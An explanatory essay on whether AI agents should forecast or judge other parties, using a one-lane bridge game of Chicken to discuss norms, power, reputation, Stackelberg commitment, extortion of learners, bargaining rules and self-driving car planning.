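# Should AI Agents Model What Others Will Do or What Others Ought to Do?

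## What does it mean to model what others will do, and what they ought to do?

An AI agent that drives a car, negotiates a price or shares a workspace needs a model of the other parties, because the results of its choices depend on theirs. That model can be a forecast of what they will do or a standard for what they ought to do. A one-lane bridge shows the difference. At such bridges in New Zealand, signs show which direction of traffic has to give way, according to *Giving way on one-lane bridges*, from the transport agency NZTA. Suppose a self-driving hatchback approaches from the side with priority while a large SUV approaches from the other side. The SUV's driver faces the give-way sign but is not slowing down.

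A *descriptive model* predicts what another agent will do. Such a model might use the SUV's speed, its distance to the bridge and the habits of drivers in similar situations to estimate a one in ten chance that the SUV will stop. A *normative model* represents what another agent ought to do by some stated standard, such as law, morality, a shared norm or rationality. Under the road code, the SUV ought to stop regardless of its speed.

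The two kinds of model also fail in different ways. If SUVs in this position turn out to stop nine times in ten, the forecast was bad and should be corrected. If they never stop, the drivers are at fault and the road code still holds. An agent that used only the road code would drive onto the bridge and risk a crash, while one that used only the forecast would brake here and whenever another driver seemed pushy.

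### What "ought" can mean

A claim about what an agent ought to do needs to specify a standard, because different standards give different answers. By the standard of rationality, an agent ought to do whatever best serves its own goals, given its beliefs. For example, an SUV driver who is late for work and confident that self-driving cars always brake rationally ought to keep going.

The same driver ought to stop, both by law and by shared norms. A *norm* is a rule of behaviour that members of a group expect one another to follow and may enforce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* uses the word for a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden, which social sanctions typically help to keep in place. Laws and shared norms usually agree, but they can differ, as on a road with a posted limit of 50 where everybody, including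 the police, treats 55 as fine.

Morality is a further standard. It usually requires drivers to obey the sign, since other people's safety depends on it. But if the SUV is carrying a passenger who is bleeding badly, the hatchback arguably ought to let it through, even though the legal right of way has not changed. Much of social science has blurred these distinctions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), researchers who saw norms mainly as external constraints on behaviour overlooked key differences between moral, social and legal norms. These differences matter for prediction as well as ethics. Someone who gives way out of moral conviction will probably do so even on an empty road at night, while someone who gives way because everyone else does may stop doing so once others no longer do.

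### Predicting people by assuming they are rational

The rational "ought" is unusual here because people use it all the time to make forecasts. The philosopher Daniel Dennett calls this method the intentional stance and, in *True Believers* (1981), compares it with two other strategies. From the physical stance, one predicts a thing's behaviour from its constitution and the laws of physics, as a cook can foresee what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one ignores how the thing works inside and assumes it will do what its makers designed it to do, which is how most of us predict what an alarm clock will do.

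Taking the intentional stance means treating a thing as a rational agent in order to predict its behavior. One first works out what beliefs and desires the agent ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. One then reasons from these to what the agent ought to do, and predicts that it will do it.

Dennett gives default rules for attributing beliefs and desires. We credit the agent with believing every truth that is relevant to its interests and available from its experience so far. We therefore assume that an SUV driver who has just passed a large sign in daylight knows about it. The default desires are survival, comfort, food, absence of pain and so on. False beliefs and self-destructive desires need a special explanation. We start by assuming perfect rationality and revise downward as the circumstances require, for instance when we notice that the driver is looking at a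 phone.

So a descriptive model can use an "ought" to make predictions. It is still descriptive because Dennett judges the strategy by how well it predicts, and anyone using it should drop the assumption of rationality where people reliably fall short of it. He sets aside the details of irrationality, which he admits are knotty. This "ought" covers only what is rational for the agent, so the method can predict that a rational driver will run the sign even if, in another sense, the driver ought to stop.

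The method also has the limitation that it settles what the agent ought to do "in many-but not all-instances". It doesn't settle the case of two vehicles at a bridge, for example, because the rational choice for the SUV driver depends on what the hatchback driver will do, and the hatchback driver's best choice depends on what the SUV driver will do.

### The bridge as a game of Chicken

Game theory deals with this kind of mutual dependence. A *payoff* is a number for how good an outcome is for a player. A *best response* is the action that gives an agent the highest expected payoff, given what it believes the others will do. The bridge has the structure of *Chicken*, a two-player game in which each side prefers that the other yield, and both do worst if neither yields. With illustrative numbers, and the hatchback's payoff first in each cell, it looks like this:

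| | SUV yields | SUV pushes |
|---|---|---|
| **Hatchback yields** | 0, 0 | −2, 5 |
| **Hatchback pushes** | 5, −2 | −10, −10 |

If both wait, neither gains anything. If one pushes across while the other waits, the one who pushes gets 5 and the one who waits loses 2. If both push, they collide and lose 10 each.

If the hatchback's software predicts with certainty that the SUV will push, its best response is to yield, for a payoff of −2 instead of −10. If it predicts with certainty that the SUV will yield, its best response is to push, for a payoff of 5 instead of 0. Yielding has the higher expected payoff once the chance of the SUV pushing rises above a little under 40 percent.

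A *Nash equilibrium* is a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others'. Chicken has two in which nobody acts at random: the SUV pushes and the hatchback yields, or the reverse. Both yielding is not an equilibrium, because either side could get 5 by pushing instead. Both pushing is not one either, because they collide and either side would have done better to yield.

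The table is symmetrical, so it favours neither the vehicle with priority nor the bigger one. Each equilibrium sustains itself once both drivers expect it, and a give-way sign works by leading them to expect the same one. If both think that priority will be respected, the hatchback's best response is to go and the SUV's is to stop, even without police there to enforce it. An SUV driver's reputation for barging through can likewise lead both to expect the other equilibrium, in which the hatchback stops. The hatchback's driver would then be predicting accurately and responding rationally, but losing the right of way every time. That outcome fails the legal standard even though both drivers are making their best response.

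### What people do and what people approve of

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri distinguishes two kinds of expectations, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. *Empirical expectations* are beliefs that enough people in the relevant group conform to a norm in a given type of situation. *Normative expectations* are beliefs that enough people expect one to conform, and may punish those who don't. On Bicchieri's account, someone follows a social norm when both are in place, and may disregard it if either is missing, even if their own view of the norm hasn't changed.

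A normative expectation is a belief about what other people think, and it can be true or false like any other belief about them. Despite its name, it therefore belongs in a descriptive model, not a normative one. Software that learns how angry most drivers get at queue-jumpers has learned a fact about drivers. Adopting a standard and judging the SUV by it is a further step.

The psychologist Robert Cialdini made a similar distinction, but his terms refer to patterns in a group, while Bicchieri's refer to one person's beliefs. In *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990), a *descriptive norm* is what most people do, and an *injunctive norm* is what most people approve or disapprove of. Descriptive norms motivate people by providing evidence of what is likely to work, and injunctive norms motivate them through the prospect of social reward or punishment. The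 paper points out that people easily confuse the two because what a group approves of is often what its members typically do.

Visitors to Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park were stealing more than a ton of fossil wood a month, and the park put up signs deploring the scale of the theft. In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) suspected that such signs might encourage theft by telling visitors how common it was. They laid out 20 marked pieces of wood at a time along each of three paths, put different signs at the entrances, and counted the missing pieces after two hours. One sign stated a descriptive norm, that many past visitors had removed wood and changed the state of the forest. Visitors who passed it took 7.92 percent of the marked pieces. Another sign stated an injunctive norm, "Please don't remove the petrified wood from the park",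 and visitors who passed it took 1.67 percent.

That is about 19 pieces out of 240 against 5 out of 300, so the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. The experiment also had no path without a sign, so it shows that one message did much worse than the other, but not that the worse one increased theft. Milder wordings of the two messages ("The vast majority of past visitors have left the petrified wood in the park" and "Please leave petrified wood in the park") had almost the same theft rates, at 5.00 and 5.33 percent.

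*Do the right thing* (Bicchieri and Xiao, 2007) tested what happens when people's expectations about what others do conflict with their expectations about what others think one ought to do. It used the dictator game, in which one player decides how to split a sum of money and the other has to accept the split. Some dictators learned what earlier players had done, some learned what earlier players thought one ought to do, and some learned both. When one message pointed to generosity and the other to selfishness, dictators' expectations about what others actually did predicted their choices, while their expectations about what others thought right had no significant effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about norms of cooperation, that "should" does not imply "will". For anyone forecasting behaviour, this is a reason not to infer what people will do from the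 rules, or even from sincere public opinion about the rules.

A forecaster needs to account for norms, because when a norm is one of the causes of behaviour, a descriptive model that omits it will predict worse. Ordinary people take norms into account. In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) gave 200 Americans short stories, one about a diner who may or may not return a tray and one about a pedestrian who may or may not drop some paper, and asked how likely various actions, desires and norms were. Participants distinguished desires from norms. Whether or not the diner wanted to return the tray, they thought the diner was more likely to return it if a norm existed. Seeing someone break the supposed norm made them doubt that it existed, and seeing a bystander object restored some of their confidence. In the littering story, a statistical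 model with both norms and desires matched participants' inferences better than one with desires alone (correlations of 0.93 and 0.77). The differences between the candidate models were less clear in the tray story.

### Power and deference

Nothing so far explains why the SUV is the one that barges. *Power* is the ability to get one's way in an interaction, and it can come from a better fallback, the ability to make others worse off, or rank. Fallback matters most in bargaining, where the *disagreement point* is what each party gets if they reach no deal. A seller with another buyer waiting, for example, can hold out for a better offer. A heavy vehicle can make a light one worse off by colliding with it. Rank is a standing that others recognise, like that of a manager or a police officer.

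Economists have mostly studied the first two. *Mapping Power Relations* (De Luca, 2025) surveys research linking bargaining power to disagreement payoffs and to who can commit or set the agenda, along with Thomas Schelling's work on credible threats. Changing one number in the bridge table shows how such an advantage works. If the SUV's payoff from a collision were −1 instead of −10, pushing would be its best response whatever the hatchback did, since −1 is better than −2 and 5 is better than 0, and the equilibrium that the sign favours would disappear.

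People also judge who is powerful. In *Reverse-Engineering an Intuitive Psychology of Power*, Okoroafor, Saxe and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments on which of two players people saw as more powerful across 30 economic games. They compared three formal measures, each based on a difference between the players: the resources each could expect to end up with, their control over the other's resources, and how many options they had. A combination of expected resources and number of options fitted the judgements best.

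A good fallback fits that result well, because it raises what a party can expect and gives it the option of walking away. The ability to make the other player worse off is closest to control over that player's resources, which the best-fitting combination left out. I would not read this as evidence that threats don't matter.

 

A successful threat also changes what each player can expect to end up with, so some of its effect may show up in expected resources. The experiments measured who looks powerful, which may differ from who prevails. None of the three measures includes rank, which depends on recognition that people bring to a game from outside it.

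*Deference* is yielding a resource, a turn or a judgement to another party because of who that party is or how one expects it to act. *Children’s social evaluation toward prestige-based and dominance-based powerholders* uses paired stories to separate two reasons people defer, fear and respect. In one pair, a scary king keeps the peace by violently scolding wrongdoers, and a kind king keeps it by sharing knowledge.

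Respecting someone's knowledge is different from accepting their right to command. The hatchback might brake at the bridge because the SUV is about to barge through, or because a police officer is waving the SUV across, against the sign. A log of speeds and positions might be identical in both cases. In the first case, the hatchback defers to mere power and would have no reason to brake if there were no risk of a crash. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* describes mere power as working entirely through threats and offers, with no need for a favourable attitude from the person who gives in.

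The officer's signal is supposed to be a reason in itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), most theorists hold that a legitimate authority's directives give *content-independent* reasons, meaning that the subject has a reason to comply because of who issued the directive, whatever its merits. The philosopher Joseph Raz adds that such directives pre-empt some of the subject's other reasons, so the driver should not weigh the signal against being in a hurry. A manager's instruction can override an employee's view about the most efficient way to work, but not the objection that the task is dangerous. Similarly, an officer's wave would not oblige anyone to drive onto a collapsing bridge.

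A state has *de facto* authority when it keeps public order and people generally obey it because many of them believe it has a right to rule. This is more than bare power but less than legitimate authority. Surveys and observation could in principle settle whether a state has it, since that is a descriptive question. Whether those people's belief is correct is a normative question, and philosophers disagree about what gives a state the right to rule. Thomas Hobbes thought that any body able to do the job of a de facto authority was justified by that ability and deserved obedience. Most later philosophers have distinguished de facto from legitimate authority, and on their view no amount of data about who obeys whom can show that anyone ought to obey.

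## Why does an agent that only predicts give way to the stronger side?

A hatchback's forecast and payoffs are enough to make it brake for a barging SUV, even without a rule that it should defer. Let p be the probability that the SUV pushes. With the payoffs in the Chicken table, the hatchback's expected payoff from yielding is −2p. Pushing earns it 5 if the SUV yields and −10 if the SUV pushes, for an expected payoff of 5(1 − p) − 10p = 5 − 15p. Yielding is the best response when −2p > 5 − 15p, or when p is greater than 5/13 (about 38 percent). If nine SUVs in ten push, yielding earns −1.8 on average and pushing earns −8.5.

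The right of way affects this calculation only through the give-way sign, which lowers p. Strength matters a great deal, because a stronger vehicle loses less in a crash. The threshold is the gain from pushing successfully (5) divided by that gain plus the extra loss from crashing instead of yielding (8). If the hatchback lost 100 in a crash instead of 10, its threshold would fall to 5/103, or about 5 percent. If the SUV were so heavy that it lost only 3, its threshold would be 5/6, or about 83 percent. If each driver then thought the other had a 50 percent chance of pushing, the hatchback would yield and the SUV would go, although both had applied the same rule to the same forecast.

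Giving way is easy to defend here. A crash is the worst outcome for the hatchback, and yielding avoids it. Pushing by mistake is also worse than yielding by mistake. The hatchback misses out on 5 if it yields to an SUV that would have stopped, but pushing against one that keeps going loses it 8 more than yielding would have. With realistic figures for injury and death, the difference would be far larger. Software that treated the road code as a forecast might put p at 5 percent and expect to gain 4.25 by pushing. If p were really 90 percent, its first attempt could kill the people in the car.

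The calculation becomes a problem when these encounters repeat, because it treats p as fixed, while what SUV drivers do depends partly on what hatchbacks do. Once a driver has a reputation for pushing, the hatchback yields and the driver collects 5 at every crossing without ever having to collide. The hatchback never finds out what would have happened if it had gone first, so a driver who is bluffing keeps this reputation as easily as one who is reckless. If the software forecasts by type of vehicle, every SUV driver benefits from the reputation, including those who would have stopped.

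A player can build such a reputation quickly. In *Lecture 9* of an MIT course, Wolitzky (2024) explains a theorem by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine about a patient player who meets a long series of opponents. Each opponent sees the record so far and cares only about its own round. Suppose the opponents start with a 1 percent suspicion that this player is a type that always pushes. Every time the player pushes when they thought it less than 5/13 likely, their suspicion grows by a factor of at least 13/5, or 2.6. It can't pass 100 percent, so this can happen at most four times. After that, every opponent yields. They yield because they expect a push, even if they aren't convinced that the player is the type that always pushes, and even if it isn't.

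On the bridge, though, those four contests would be collisions, which few drivers would accept for the sake of a later advantage. The theorem also assumes that everyone observes past actions perfectly. When others see only noisy signs of those actions, a player who isn't really committed eventually loses the reputation, because the player benefits from acting against it now and then.

### Committing first

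Game theorists describe this advantage with the *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader commits to a policy first and a follower then makes its best response. In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader chooses the commitment that gives it the highest payoff after the follower responds, and that payoff is its *Stackelberg value*. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) points out that this value is never lower than the leader's payoff in any Nash equilibrium, and is often higher.

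If the SUV is the leader and commits to pushing every time, the hatchback yields and the SUV gets 5. If the SUV commits to pushing less often, but still more than 5/13 of the time, the hatchback still yields, but the SUV earns nothing when both wait. Below 5/13, the hatchback pushes and the SUV loses at least 2. The SUV's best commitment is therefore to push every time. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, found the same equilibrium in a simulated one-lane bridge game, where the leader always bullies.

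An agent that leads can sometimes do best by giving way part of the time. *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?* (Karabag, Smith and colleagues, 2023) describes a car with the right of way and a pedestrian who may jaywalk. The pedestrian scores 1 for crossing at once, whatever the car does. Waiting scores 2 if the car stops and 0 if it drives on. If the pedestrian waits, the car scores 2 for driving on and 0 for stopping. If the pedestrian steps out, the car has to make an emergency stop and scores −8. When the pedestrian knows the car's policy, the car does best by stopping slightly more than half the time, which is just enough to make waiting better than crossing. The car then averages about 1 per encounter.

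But pedestrians can't read a car's software. If this pedestrian has seen only one of the car's past actions and judges the car by it, the pedestrian will be misled about half the time, and the car's expected payoff in the second encounter is about −1.5. A leader that does the same thing every time avoids this problem, because one observation reveals its policy. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) adds that in almost all two-player games, the leader's best commitment is either a single fixed action that is robust to small changes in how the follower responds, or a random mixture that isn't. Always pushing is a fixed action, so it is easy for others to learn and robust for the leader.

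*Implicit Negotiation in Repeated Games* (Littman and Stone, 2001) presents two simple computer strategies for a leader. *Bully* works out the follower's best response to each action Bully could take, then always plays the action that leaves Bully best off. *Godfather* chooses a pair of actions that gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves alone, and plays its half. If the other player doesn't play the other half, Godfather spends the next round holding that player to its guaranteed minimum.

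Littman and Stone ran these strategies against Q-learners, which are programs that learn from experience how many points each action tends to earn. In their version of Chicken, each player gets 3 points if both veer and 1 if neither does. If only one veers, that player gets 1.5 and the other gets 3.5. Each match lasted 30,000 rounds, and they averaged the scores from the last 5,000.

| Strategy | Score against a learner with no memory | Score against a learner that remembers its last action |
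|---|---|---|
| Bully | 3.38 | 3.37 |
| Godfather | 2.85 | 2.95 |

Bully would have scored 3.5 if the learners had always yielded. They chose at random one time in ten, so they went straight in about one round in twenty, which accounts for the difference. The learners earned about 1.5 a round against Bully, half of what they would have earned if both players had veered.

A crash in this game is only half a point worse than yielding. If a crash lost 1,000 points, bullying would be ruinous against a follower that went straight by accident in one round in twenty. How well bullying works also depends on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, Bully scored about 1.2. Godfather scored 2.95 in that game against the learner with a memory, but only 1.38 against the one without, because a threat works only on a player that can connect a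 punishment with its own actions.

Like the yielding hatchback, Bully relies only on prediction, with no view of what anyone ought to do. But it predicts how the other side will react to Bully's policy. So an agent that only predicts doesn't have to defer. It defers when it treats the other side's behaviour as fixed and ignores its own influence on it.

### Exploiting agents that learn

In some games, learning makes an agent exploitable, even though the ability to change its behaviour when it does badly might seem to make it safer than an agent with a fixed forecast.

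Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, studied two players, X and Y, who play the prisoner's dilemma indefinitely. In each round, both get 3 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. They showed that X can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run scores, whatever Y does, with a strategy that depends only on the previous round. In an *extortion strategy*, X chooses a multiple and ensures that its gain above 1, the score for mutual defection, is that multiple of Y's gain above 1.

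To make the multiple 3, for example, X can cooperate with these probabilities:

- 11/13 after both players cooperated
- 1/2 after X cooperated and Y defected
- 7/26 after X defected and Y cooperated
- 0 after both defected

If Y always defects, the two soon get stuck in mutual defection and score 1 each. If Y cooperates more, both scores rise, but X's rises three times as fast. Y does best by always cooperating, which gives Y about 1.91 and X about 3.73. A Y that keeps adjusting its strategy to raise its own score ends up always cooperating, as it did in all of Press and Dyson's simulations. A longer memory doesn't help Y, because any long-memory strategy gives X the same score as some short-memory strategy would.

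The result assumes that the game has no foreseeable end, that X keeps its strategy fixed, and that Y adjusts only to its own score. If Y realises that X might change course, it can refuse to cooperate and accept a loss in the hope of better terms. That is futile if X has set the strategy and, as Press and Dyson put it, "gone to lunch". Dimou and McAvoy (2025), in *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games*, describe the extensions of the mathematics to long memories and to games where later rounds count for less as incompletely understood.

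People can be extorted too. In the laboratory experiments in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, subjects played against programs that used either extortionate or generous strategies. When the game was long and the subjects knew they were facing a computer, extortion earned more than generosity, and people eventually cooperated with both kinds of program at similar rates. This is what we would expect if people see no point in protesting to a machine. *Outlearning extortioners*, by contrast, argues that "unbending" strategies, which don't give in to extortion, can foster fairness and cooperation.

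Deng and colleagues asked more broadly how much a player can earn from an opponent that learns well by the usual standard, *regret*. A learner's regret is how much more it would have earned by playing its single best action in every round. A *no-regret* learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on. They proved that a leader facing such a learner can get arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value per round.

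On the bridge, if the SUV pushes every time, the hatchback loses 8 more whenever it pushes than when it yields. It can't keep pushing in a fixed share of the rounds without building up regret, so an agent guaranteed to learn well will end up yielding almost always. The proof assumes that the game is long, that later rounds count as much as earlier ones, and that for any two of the learner's actions, each is sometimes better than the other. The leader also has to know the game's payoffs.

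Sometimes the leader can do even better than its Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues showed this for *mean-based* learners, which mostly play whichever action has the best total record so far. Many popular learning algorithms work this way. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, gives a clear account of their example, shown here with the leader's payoff first and 0.01 standing in for a very small number:

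| | Learner plays Left | Learner plays Middle | Learner plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Leader plays Up** | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Leader plays Down** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader's Stackelberg value is 0, but it can average about 1 per round by playing Up for 500 rounds and then Down for 500. Over the first half, Left would have given the learner a total of 5, Right 0 and Middle −500, so the learner plays Left. Once the leader switches to Down, Left's total falls below Right's within about five rounds. The learner then moves to Right, which gives the leader 2 per round. Middle would now be much better for the learner, but its total takes the whole second half to recover from −500. At the end, no single action would have given the learner more over the 1,000 rounds than the 0 it got, so it has no regret.

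A stricter kind of learner, called a *no-swap-regret* learner, avoids this trap because it also does well on the rounds in which it played each particular action. It would look at just the rounds in which it played Right, notice that Middle would have given it a higher payoff, and switch. Deng and colleagues proved that a leader can't get more than its Stackelberg value from such a learner. The same limit holds for any no-regret learner if it has only two actions or if the two players' payoffs always add up to the same total.

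These safeguards stop a leader from manipulating the learner over time, but they don't help the hatchback. It has only two actions, so the limit applies, but the SUV's Stackelberg value is already 5, the highest payoff in the table. The SUV doesn't need to manipulate the hatchback to get it.

### When the leader's advantage disappears

More elaborate exploitation is often infeasible. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) shows that a leader who doesn't know the learner's payoffs can't always secure its Stackelberg value, even after narrowing those payoffs down to two possibilities. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that in some games, the number of rounds needed to find the right commitment against a mean-based learner grows exponentially with the number of actions. Even when the payoffs and the learning rule are fully known, *The Complexity of Strategizing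 Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that no efficient method can come close to the best plan against a mean-based learner in every game, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. These are worst-case results, and Chicken is an easy case because a driver only has to notice that cautious cars always brake.

Having several learners can hurt or help the leader. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022) gives an example with two learners in which the leader gets less than its Stackelberg value. But Collina, Fullerton and colleagues (2026), in *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games*, showed that a group of learners can be manipulated even if each has no swap regret. They designed algorithms that protect the group, but every learner must follow the scheme and compute a Nash equilibrium in every round.

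In a one-off encounter between strangers, the leader has no chance to teach the follower anything, so the results about learning don't apply, but the yielding threshold still does. A hatchback that has never met the SUV's driver can predict from what SUVs usually do, and brake. The SUV's driver no longer has a reason to sacrifice anything to build a reputation, because there won't be a later crossing at which to benefit from it.

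A threat can also fail when everyone knows which encounter will be the last. In Reinhard Selten's *chain store paradox*, a shop chain would like to fight its first few rivals to scare off the rest. But it has no reason to fight the last one, so it has no reason to fight the one before, and so on back to the start. As Wolitzky explains, even a small chance that the chain is the type that always fights restores the threat until near the end.

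The leader also has to be unable to back out. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2017) stresses that the model requires an absolute commitment. An SUV driver who can still brake hasn't made one. If the hatchback is already on the bridge and the SUV driver sees it in time, the driver's best response is to stop, and the smaller car has the advantage.

Two would-be leaders can do each other a lot of harm. Two Bully players in Littman and Stone's game would both go straight for ever and score 1 each, and on the bridge they would collide. Reputation is less reliable against an equally patient opponent, who may hold out for a long time before conceding. The losses suffered while convincing that opponent can cancel out everything the reputation would have gained. Littman and Stone suggest persuading the leader that one cannot understand threats as another defence, because a Godfather player gains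 nothing by punishing someone who will never connect the punishment with their own actions.

### Bargaining

Negotiators can divide money in many ways, unlike the right to cross the bridge first, so the stronger side gets a larger share. Suppose two parties can split 100 if they agree. Without a deal, the first gets 40 from another buyer and the second gets nothing. These fallbacks are their disagreement points.

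In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution to such problems. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the split that maximises the product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement points. If the first party gets x, the product is (x − 40)(100 − x). It peaks at x = 70, so the split is 70 and 30. Each party receives its disagreement point plus half of the 60 that agreement adds.

Nash derived the rule from four conditions. No other deal should be better for both sides, and parties in identical positions should get the same payoff. The result shouldn't change if we measure a party's payoff in different units or remove options the parties wouldn't have chosen.

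When two parties are splitting money and their payoffs rise evenly with it, a party gains half a unit for every unit by which its own fallback improves or the other side's worsens. If the first party could credibly threaten to make the second lose 20 if there were no deal, the disagreement points would be 40 and −20, and the solution would move to 80 and 20 without the first party having to carry out the threat.

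Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected to Nash's last condition and proposed a different rule in 1975. In the *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution*, each side gains in proportion to the most it could have gained. In the example, the first party could gain at most 60 (by taking all 100), and so could the second (by leaving the first with 40). The gains are therefore equal, and the result is again 70 and 30.

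The two rules give different splits if a regulation caps the second party's share at 40. Nash's solution stays at 70 and 30, because the cap removes only splits that the parties wouldn't have chosen anyway. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule divides the surplus in proportion to the most each party could gain, which is now 60 and 40, so the parties end up with 76 and 24.

Either rule can be used to predict what capable bargainers will agree on or to decide what an arbitrator ought to impose. Both take the disagreement points as given. If the first party has its 40 because it cornered the market or threatened the other buyers, it still gets the larger share under both rules. A negotiating agent that used one of them only to predict would ask for 30 when it represented the weaker side, without considering whether the other side got its advantage fairly.

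The *ultimatum game* leaves even less room for haggling. A proposer suggests how to split 100, and the responder accepts or refuses. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cares only about money should accept any positive amount, and a proposer who predicts this should offer 1. The proposer is a Stackelberg leader because the rules commit it to its offer.

Experiments since the early 1980s contradict this prediction. People have often refused offers of less than about a fifth of the total, and most proposers have offered between 40 and 50 percent. Suppose the total is 100, and responders accept an offer of 10 only 30 percent of the time but accept 40 in 95 percent of cases. Offering 10 then earns the proposer 27 on average, while offering 40 earns 57. An entirely selfish proposer that only predicts would therefore offer 40, because it has to account for the responders'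 sense of fairness.

Prediction therefore favours whoever others expect to hold firm, whether they are enforcing a norm or breaking one. To hold firm, however, a responder who is offered 10 must be willing to refuse it and lose 10 that day, which is worthwhile only if future proposers learn from the refusal. A negotiating program that accepts every positive offer never takes that loss, but proposers who know how it works will offer it almost nothing.

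## How do self-driving cars predict other road users, and who gets to go first?

A self-driving car at a one-lane bridge has a few seconds to work out whether the oncoming driver will yield. Typically, one part of its software forecasts what nearby road users will do, and another plans a path and speed based on the forecast. Many of the difficulties come from connecting the two, because what other people do depends partly on what the car does.

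### From recorded driving to a plan

A *trajectory* is a series of positions over time. Engineers train models to predict trajectories using recordings of real traffic, such as a public dataset from the robotaxi company Waymo. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes the dataset as 104,000 scenes, each 9.1 seconds long, with a detailed map and the positions of vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians recorded ten times a second. The model receives the first second of a scene and predicts the trajectories for the next eight. Training adjusts the model to reduce the distance between the predicted and actual positions.

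Prediction models for self-driving cars often produce several possible futures, with a probability for each. For example, an SUV near a bridge may stop at the give-way line or keep going. The average of these two futures would put it halfway over the line, where no sensible driver would stop.

These models are purely descriptive. If drivers in the recordings roll through stop signs, or stop less often for pedestrians of some races than others, an accurate model will predict the same behavior.

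A second of movement also says little about what kind of person is driving. In *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles* (2019), Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues estimated this using *social value orientation*, a measure from psychology of how much weight someone gives to other people's outcomes compared with their own. They express it as an angle, φ:

utility = cos(φ) × own payoff + sin(φ) × other's payoff

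An angle of 0° describes an egoist, 45° describes someone who weighs their own interests and the other person's equally, and a negative angle describes someone who gains from the other's loss. The software estimates which angle best explains a driver's movements. Including these estimates reduced errors in predicting human trajectories by 25 percent.

The angle can matter a lot on the bridge. With the payoffs in the Chicken table, an egoistic SUV driver gets 5 from going first and −2 from letting the hatchback go. A driver at 45° gets about 2.1 either way, so they don't mind who goes first as long as someone does and nobody crashes.

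A car can predict other drivers accurately and still ignore how its own actions will change what they do. In *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions* (2016), Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues built a planner that accounts for the other driver's reaction. They first inferred from demonstrations what human drivers seem to value, such as making progress and keeping away from other cars. The planner treats the car as a Stackelberg leader, which chooses its action first, and the human as the follower, who responds.

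In simulations, the self-driving car merged in front of a human driver to make them slow down. At a junction, it backed up slightly to encourage the human to go first. Nobody had programmed either tactic. But merging in front works only if the other driver is paying attention and willing to brake, and a robotaxi company can't rely on that with every driver.

### The freezing robot problem

Too much caution can bring a robot to a halt, which engineers call the *freezing robot problem*. *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010), by Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause, describes how this happens in crowds. The further ahead a robot predicts, the less certain its predictions of each person's position become. Eventually the possible positions fill the space in front of it, every path looks unsafe, and it stops. People get through the same crowd because they make room for one another, but a robot that predicts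 each person's movement separately doesn't account for this.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) describe a version of the problem that gets worse as people learn. If a vehicle stops whenever someone is in its path, pedestrians soon learn they can step in front of it at any time, and on a busy street it may then hardly move. Better forecasts don't help, because a vehicle that correctly predicts everyone will step out has even more reason to stop.

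### GamePlan and the most aggressive driver

One way to keep traffic moving is to identify who is least likely to wait and let them go first. Chandra and Manocha (2021), in *GamePlan*, do this for junctions without signals, roundabouts and merging traffic. They assume that drivers follow no right-of-way rules and don't communicate. The method has four steps:

1. Cameras or laser sensors track the vehicles for five seconds.
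2. An algorithm called CMetric gives each driver a score for aggressiveness. It treats vehicles as points in a network and the distances between them as links. The score rises as a vehicle comes up to new neighbours that are no faster than it is, so a driver who speeds, overtakes and weaves through traffic builds up a high score.
3. Each driver's score becomes their bid in an auction, modelled on the ones search engines use to sell advertising slots.
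4. The highest bidder goes first, the second highest goes next, and so on.

Chandra and Manocha compared this with auctions in which drivers bid money, go in order of arrival, or bid at random. In a simulated four-way junction, they varied the share of aggressive drivers and the number of vehicles. The collision rates, in percent, included these:

| How the turns were set | 20% chance that a driver is aggressive | 50% chance that a driver is aggressive | Ten vehicles, one aggressive |
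|---|---|---|---|
| Random bids | 14.79 | 37.77 | 17.90 |
| Order of arrival | 7.18 | 15.87 | 8.91 |
| Money bids | 2.48 | 8.29 | 3.62 |
| GamePlan | 0.33 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

The other methods do worse because they sometimes schedule an aggressive driver to go late, and the driver goes early anyway. GamePlan largely avoids this by scheduling aggressive drivers to go when they would have gone anyway.

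GamePlan also did well against planners that don't use auctions. With ten vehicles, it had collisions in 0.6 percent of runs and deadlocks in 0.2 percent, while two earlier game-theoretic planners had rates of 20 percent for both. Some of the rival planners had no public code, so the comparison depends on how well Chandra and Manocha matched the original set-ups.

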